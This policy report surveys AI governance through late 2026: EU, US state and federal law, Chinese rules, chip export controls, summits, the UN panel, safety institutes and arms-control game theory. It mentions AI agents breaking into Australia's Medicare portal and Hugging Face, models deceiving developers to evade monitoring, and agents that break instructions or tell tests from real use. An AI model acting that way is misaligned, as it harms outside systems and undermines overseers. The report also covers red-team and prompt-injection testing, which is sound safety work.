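The investigation may depend on a gap in the act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. A company could argue that the act does not cover the actions of an agent it uses only in its own laboratory, because that agent has never been on the market.

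The Commission could reply by pointing out that the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before a sale were exempt. The Commission could also argue that an internal agent is often a version of a model the company already sells in Europe. This second argument seems strong when that is true, but it would not help with an entirely new model, and a developer's newest model is often its most capable.

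After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI's security team recorded the breach at least four weeks before the company told Australia. If the agent had instead broken into a health ministry's server in Lisbon, the code would have given OpenAI five days to tell the AI Office, provided that the act applied and the breach counted as serious. If the act did not apply, OpenAI would have had no duty under it to tell the office.

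In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, then criticised the EU for having learned of the break-in from a company's blog, 高 reports.

### The first AI treaty leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

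Under Article 3, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, so it would not cover an army's use of AI to choose targets. For national security, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention, but must still act consistently with international law and respect its own democratic institutions. If an intelligence agency used AI to sort through phone records, its government could decline to apply the convention but would still have to respect its existing human rights obligations.

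Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks through other appropriate measures. This gives a government that is reluctant to regulate companies a lot of discretion.

By late 2025 the convention had 17 signatories, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but none had ratified it. China and Russia had not signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council does not appear to have announced by early December 2026 that the convention had taken effect. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the current government rejects international control of AI and is unlikely to ratify. Even when the convention is in force, parties will mainly have to report on what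 they have done and meet to discuss it.

### California and New York

Two American states have gone further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The New York law, which the legislature has since amended, closely resembles California's.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
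|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model on the EU market | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
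| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 is largely about security. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

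Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also follow it, which makes otherwise voluntary commitments legally binding, and California can punish a developer that breaks them. But each developer writes its own framework, and California cannot punish it for committing to too little. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

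The incident rules are narrow too. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and nothing known about it suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it to California.

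SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Using a Californian model to plan a lawful US air strike would therefore fall outside the definition, however many people the strike killed.

A $1 million penalty is small for a company that spends billions on computing, so publicity and SB 53's whistleblower protections may have more influence than fines. Congress could also override the state AI laws, and in December 2025 Donald Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

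### Three proposals in Congress

Congress began to consider serious limits on frontier developers only in 2026. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports under one national standard, to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found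 that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that had been put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

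Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Even an agent running only in a laboratory would need to meet federal standards, which would close the gap in the European law. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so Australia might have had a claim over the Medicare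 breach.

The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

None of the three is law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

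In the meantime, the administration relies on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as continued self-regulation. The companies now have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and they have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These deadlines make compliance easy to check, but a company that misses one breaks no AI law. The closest thing to a penalty is the general ban on deceiving consumers, which regulators might use against a company that publicly misrepresented its safety work.

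### What China requires

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, earlier than any comparable Western law. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The service must not produce content that endangers national security, incites subversion of the state or damages national unity. By March 2025 the internet regulator had registered 346 services.

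These duties are concrete, and the regulator can stop a service from operating. But they mostly protect the political security of the Chinese state. A chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings breaches them more clearly than a model that could help someone attack another country's power grid. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal agents or most military work.

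Chinese officials know about the other dangers. A governance framework published by a national standards committee in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. This is a general duty on the government and sets no specific standard for developers to meet.

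### How Washington controls chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The US government can therefore restrict the supply to China without inspecting anything there. It does so under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department decide which goods need an export licence. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

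The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips above set limits on processing power and data transfer | Nvidia made versions for China with slower data transfer |
| October 2023 | Dropped the data transfer limit and judged chips by processing power | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China |
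| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and controls on some model weights | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China stopped |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it |
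| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way to licences for the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25% | Officials began judging applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips abroad and added five countries | Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain licences |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term tightening "in fits and starts". The H200 decision was the largest loosening. Regulators score a chip by multiplying the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. That is more than three times the limit that had kept such chips out of China, and nearly seven times the H20's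 score.

### Closing the rental loophole

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. A data centre in Malaysia would buy the chips lawfully, and engineers in Beijing would use them over the internet.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Computing counts as significant above a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips.

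DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have roughly the same score as an H200. The cluster's total score would have been about 32 million, nearly three times the new limit. A company could try to rent smaller groups of chips from several operators, but BIS combines the scores of data centres that share work over a network. Separate clusters would be good enough for answering users' questions but much less useful for training one large model.

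BIS also extended its licence requirement to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. Customers with American headquarters can avoid this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made contestable claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal, so the deadline may lead to lawsuits.

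The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators had been looking at the company since 2024 as part of an inquiry into chips reaching China, according to CNN reporting cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. He told Congress in December that he had not known of any chips being diverted through Megaspeed, Hashim and colleagues report. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

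The government has punished other sellers. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. That December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. No developer has faced anything similar under AI safety laws. Still, the Megaspeed inquiry went on for two years before the rules changed, and a seller is liable only if it knew or had good reason to know where the chips were going.

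### Have the controls held China back?

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the American research group Epoch AI compared two of the largest AI data centres. It estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

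The comparison fits the view that the controls work, especially because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines Huawei's suppliers need to make better chips. But it covers only one site in each country and leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia for some years even without the controls, so the 7% figure is good evidence that China is short of computing power but weaker evidence that the controls caused the shortage.

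DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Six months later, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. It had trained the underlying model on H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The controls appear to have slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but not to have kept them far from the frontier.

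### Safeguard or competition?

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls are a safeguard. Chips are the one ingredient of a frontier model that a government can count and stop at a border. The 2022 rule cited China's use of advanced computing in weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses, all reasonable concerns. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced controls could keep China from matching American AI and turning it to military use. A lead might also give American developers time to make their models safer before a rival caught up, but only if they used the time for that.

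Critics see the chip controls as an attempt to win a race with China. Weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. China has objected that the controls abuse the concept of national security to hold back its development. Huang called them a failure in 2025 because they had taken away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips. He and Amodei both had money at stake, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

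The H200 licences are the strongest evidence for the critics. Giving the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's price would not stop the chip from helping China's army design weapons. A government could defend the sale on other grounds, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but that is a competitive strategy too. The wording of the November rule also supports their view. BIS (2026) described the rule's aims as protecting national security and promoting "the global adoption of American technology", and credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, and the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

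The two descriptions are compatible. The controls may well slow China's military use of AI, which would make them a safeguard for the United States and its allies against one adversary. They do nothing about accidents or misuse at home. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, belonged to a company the controls are meant to keep ahead. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford, train any model it likes and run it without telling BIS what the model can do.

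In the November rule, BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and can remove its safeguards. The repealed controls, which the government had never enforced, would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. They came closer than anything else in the American export rules to treating a dangerous model itself as a hazard.

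## What institutions have been set up, and what can they do?

Since 2023 governments have created bodies to discuss, study and test AI, but most of them cannot compel anyone to do anything. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The UN has a scientific panel and a global forum on AI, but neither may deal with military uses. The officials who license American chip exports can refuse a sale, but they do not examine what developers build with the chips.

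### Four summits and a change of subject

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit series has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host sets the agenda and drafts a text, which governments can endorse without taking on any legal duty.

| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which did not attend |
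| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 62 states, the EU and the African Union, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

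The first two summits focused on dangerous models. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. California's SB 53 has since made much of the first promise legally binding on large developers.

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused on the uses and benefits of AI. Bruun and colleagues report that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to follow up on their promises from Seoul. Many safety researchers were disappointed, and the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the summit's statement. Others welcomed the change because it made room for existing problems, such as large models' energy use and poor performance in languages other than English. Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign,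 citing national security and "global governance".

More governments endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit than any earlier summit text, and the United States returned as a signatory, but it contained little that a government might want to refuse. The countries outside the small Bletchley group had good reasons to want a broader agenda. The drawback was that the summits stopped being a place where the United States, China and the leading companies talked mainly about catastrophic risks.

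### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led. Britain pays for its secretariat. DSIT, the British technology ministry, published an interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio was not on the official programme at the Paris summit the next month, but he discussed the report at side events.

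More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in February 2026. They wrote that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so good test results are less reassuring. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

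The report assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. Companies are not obliged to provide information for it, so it relies on published research and on what developers choose to disclose.

### A UN panel that may not study armies

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. The resolution created a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

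The UN picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Staff from several UN agencies support the panel but cannot review or approve its findings. This gives it more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI panel must publish a report every year, but it may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

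The consensus broke in February 2026, when the United States asked for a vote on the list of panel members. The list passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's links to state institutions might be a conflict of interest. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to return to its core missions, naming international peace and security first. But resolution 79/325 restricts both bodies to "the non-military domain", so security is the area of AI where they can help least.

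Under this restriction, the panel may assess, for example, what a criminal gang could do with a model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software, but not what an army's cyber unit could do with it. In its first report, the panel applied the same distinction to weapons of mass destruction (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It discussed private groups using AI to make biological weapons, but treated chemical and biological risks as outside its remit to the extent that they concern the military.

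This may not matter much for a general-purpose model, because governments can learn a good deal about what an army could do with it from findings about what a gang could do. It matters more for technology that only armed forces use. No UN scientific body has the job of finding out how often targeting software is wrong, or whether AI in early-warning systems reduces false alarms, so governments debating those questions have to rely largely on what armies and their suppliers tell them.

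The panel published its first report in July 2026, and parts of it bear on security anyway. The panel estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it found evidence that AI agents already break instructions. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few people measure whether they work. The panel wrote that governance "risks becoming symbolic" without such measurement.

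### Who wants the UN in charge?

The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The case for such a meeting is that most countries had no forum in which to discuss AI governance. A United Nations advisory body had found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined.

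The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its two chairs. At the opening, António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue is not allowed to address. The United States had skipped the launch event in 2025 but sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in the written submissions that preceded the meeting. Governments' top priority was getting help to build their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

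In late November 2026 Russia asked the Second Committee, the General Assembly's committee for economic and development questions, to endorse the first year's work of both bodies. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) and the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) both reported 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

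The draft affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in the debate on non-military AI. It also called for transferring technology to poorer countries and strengthening "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own data and networks. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Russia's delegate said afterwards that Western governments had resisted both giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern that a few states and companies hold the technology.

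The opponents gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it was meant to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

Many of the 57 probably objected to Russia speaking for a process they support, rather than to the UN itself. EU governments had welcomed the panel in February, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called the Dialogue a milestone. The 79 votes in favor are also a weaker mandate than they appear, since Mexico voted yes while asking states to respect the panel's and the Dialogue's existing mandates. The vote suggests that many developing countries want the UN to coordinate because they hope to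 get technology and a say in the rules, but nobody in the committee was proposing that the UN inspect laboratories.

China is also setting up its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based there. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which does not suggest that it will be able to inspect anyone either.

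### Government testers who need an invitation

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test frontier models. The institutes come closer to a safeguard than the summits and reports do, because their staff can find a dangerous capability before a model is released.

The British institute is part of the technology ministry. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom used to work for AI companies. It has no statutory basis and no legal right to access models, so developers give it access voluntarily. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every model they tested.

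The American institute began at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small sum compared with the British institute's budget. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report.

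Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks included assessing foreign AI and guarding against what the administration considered burdensome regulation of American companies by foreign governments.

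The renamed institutes continued their technical work. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also suited the US administration, which wanted customers to buy American AI.

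Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests to make their methods more comparable. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, so the network covers the developers of only one of the two leading AI powers.

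### Would compulsory testing be better?

In June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days, or whether CAISI's agreements will be part of the scheme.

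A developer could therefore give testers the full 30 days, a weekend or no access at all. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer could release it the next morning without breaking the order. Officials could respond by warning the public or no longer buying from the company. Most leading developers have cooperated, partly because some testers have security clearances and know things about weapons that the companies don't. But voluntary access is likely to fail when it matters most, when a company is behind its rivals and the test result is bad.

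Testing before release would also have missed the Medicare breach, because the OpenAI agent responsible was internal. The UN panel noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. If developers keep more of their strongest models for internal use, pre-release tests will cover less of the danger.

Of these governments, only the EU has a testing body with legal powers, though its unit for evaluating models is small. Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament does not appear to have passed any. The US bills that would create a regulator with compulsory testing have not become law.

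Testers need skill as well as a legal right of access. The British institute has no such right, but it has probably learned more about frontier models than most regulators could with one. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models, and it called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". A sensible arrangement would combine the British institute's staff with the AI Office's powers.

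### What the atomic energy agency can do

People who want a stronger international body usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has existed since 1957 under its own treaty, and has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections.

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and where it is.
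2. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits.
3. They compare their measurements with the state's records. About 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is enough for the agency to consider that somebody could have made a bomb.
4. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-member board reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board did this with Iran in 2006, and sanctions followed that December.

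No AI body has anything like the last step. But the IAEA cannot enter a building by force. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced a few weeks later that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted it to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres said the next month that he favoured the idea. In 2024 his advisory body considered an AI agency but did not yet recommend one, and proposed the panel and the Dialogue instead.

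The best argument for the comparison is that training a frontier model requires chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Suppose governments agreed to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A chip like Nvidia's H200 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A data centre with 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. Inspectors who counted the chips and visited every two months could catch an undeclared run before it finished, if they could also tell what the chips had been doing.

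That condition is hard to meet. Plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it, but the same chips can train a model to design drugs or to attack networks, and they look the same from outside in either case. Inspectors would need to see records of the computing, which companies guard as trade secrets and armies as military secrets. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so models below a fixed threshold would become more capable each year. An agency might detect a huge new training run, but it could not recall a model that had been stolen or published, because copying one costs almost nothing.

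The politics of an AI agency are harder still. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and the treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power in return. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have most of the computing power and the leading developers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) gives this concentration as the reason other countries want a UN forum. Those countries could support such an agency, but they have little leverage to persuade either power to let inspectors in.

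The technical objections justify giving an agency a narrow job, such as watching the largest data centres, rather than rejecting the idea. The political objection is stronger for now, since the American government voted against even a panel that only writes reports. Supporters can fairly answer that the IAEA also began with modest powers. Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, but governments did not agree on the standard terms for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country without nuclear weapons until the early 1970s.

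## Why has concern not turned into commitments?

Most governments say they are worried about military AI, but few have accepted binding limits on it. The best explanation is that the states with the most to give up expect AI to bring them a military advantage and cannot check whether rivals would also accept limits. People also blame the consensus rule in the Geneva talks, disagreement over definitions, industry lobbying, and the view that existing law is enough. Each of these partly explains the lack of commitments, but probably none would have stopped the major powers if they had wanted an agreement.

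### The consensus rule

If the consensus rule were the main obstacle, governments would make commitments wherever no single state could block them.

The rule clearly affected the talks in Geneva. In October 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027. A month later, the review conference dropped the word "negotiate" because Russia would not accept it.

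The consensus rule explains how Russia could stop the negotiations, but not why it wanted to. It also does not explain the lack of commitments elsewhere. Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, yet the majority has not used the Assembly to open treaty negotiations. No country had a veto at the A Coruña summit either, and only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a voluntary text there. The US Congress could limit American autonomous weapons without other countries' agreement, but it has only required reports on them.

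### Military advantage

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. It argues that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they find it, and military value matters most. To make a limit work, they need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the ability to comply, and a way to check each other's compliance. It also helps if few countries have to agree.

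A follow-up article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Although nuclear weapons are far more horrible, states have kept them and largely given up chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them.

On this theory, the states that build autonomous weapons should resist limits most, and should accept them mainly on capabilities they don't want. The record fits fairly well. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose new rules, while China supports a ban on a type of weapon that hardly any commander would order. Four nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a decision their leaders have little wish to hand over to AI.

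The theory is worse at explaining timing. The United States went from supporting UN resolutions on military AI to opposing them within a year, and the theory can't account for this because the rivalry with China had hardly changed.

### An arms race in numbers

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. A state gains 3 points if only it has the weapons and loses 3 if only its rival has them. Building them takes 1 point off a state's score. The table lists A's score first.

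| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| A builds | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A scores 0 by refraining and 2 by building. If B builds, A scores −3 by refraining and −1 by building. The same is true for B, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and score −1, although both would score 0 if they refrained. A promise to refrain doesn't help, because each would still do better by breaking it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a similar concern, that a state could put itself at a strategic disadvantage by limiting its AI alone.

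The payoffs change if A and B sign a treaty with inspections, and B builds the weapons too if it catches A cheating in time. A still scores 2 if it cheats undetected, but scores −1 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, A scores 2 − 3*p* on average by cheating and 0 by staying honest, so it gains from cheating only if *p* is below two-thirds. On average, cheating gains A half a point when *p* is 50% and loses it 0.4 when *p* is 80%.

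Good inspections can make restraint stable, but only between states that expect each other to comply. If A is sure that B will cheat, then even with 80% detection A does better by cheating too (−1) than by staying honest (−1.4).

The other variation has no inspectors but adds a shared danger. Each state that builds the weapons adds a 5% chance of an accidental war in which each side would lose 50 points, so each arsenal lowers each side's score by 2.5 points on average.

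| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5.5, −0.5 |
| A builds | −0.5, −5.5 | −6, −6 |

A now does better by not building, whatever B does, and neither state needs inspectors because neither wants to cheat. But this holds only if the risk of an accident is large enough. Building always gained a state 2 points in the first table, so the expected loss from an accident must exceed 2 points, which here requires a chance above 4%. A government that puts the chance at 1% will still build. Governments' beliefs about accidents therefore matter a great deal, and Russia has told the UN that AI makes errors less likely.

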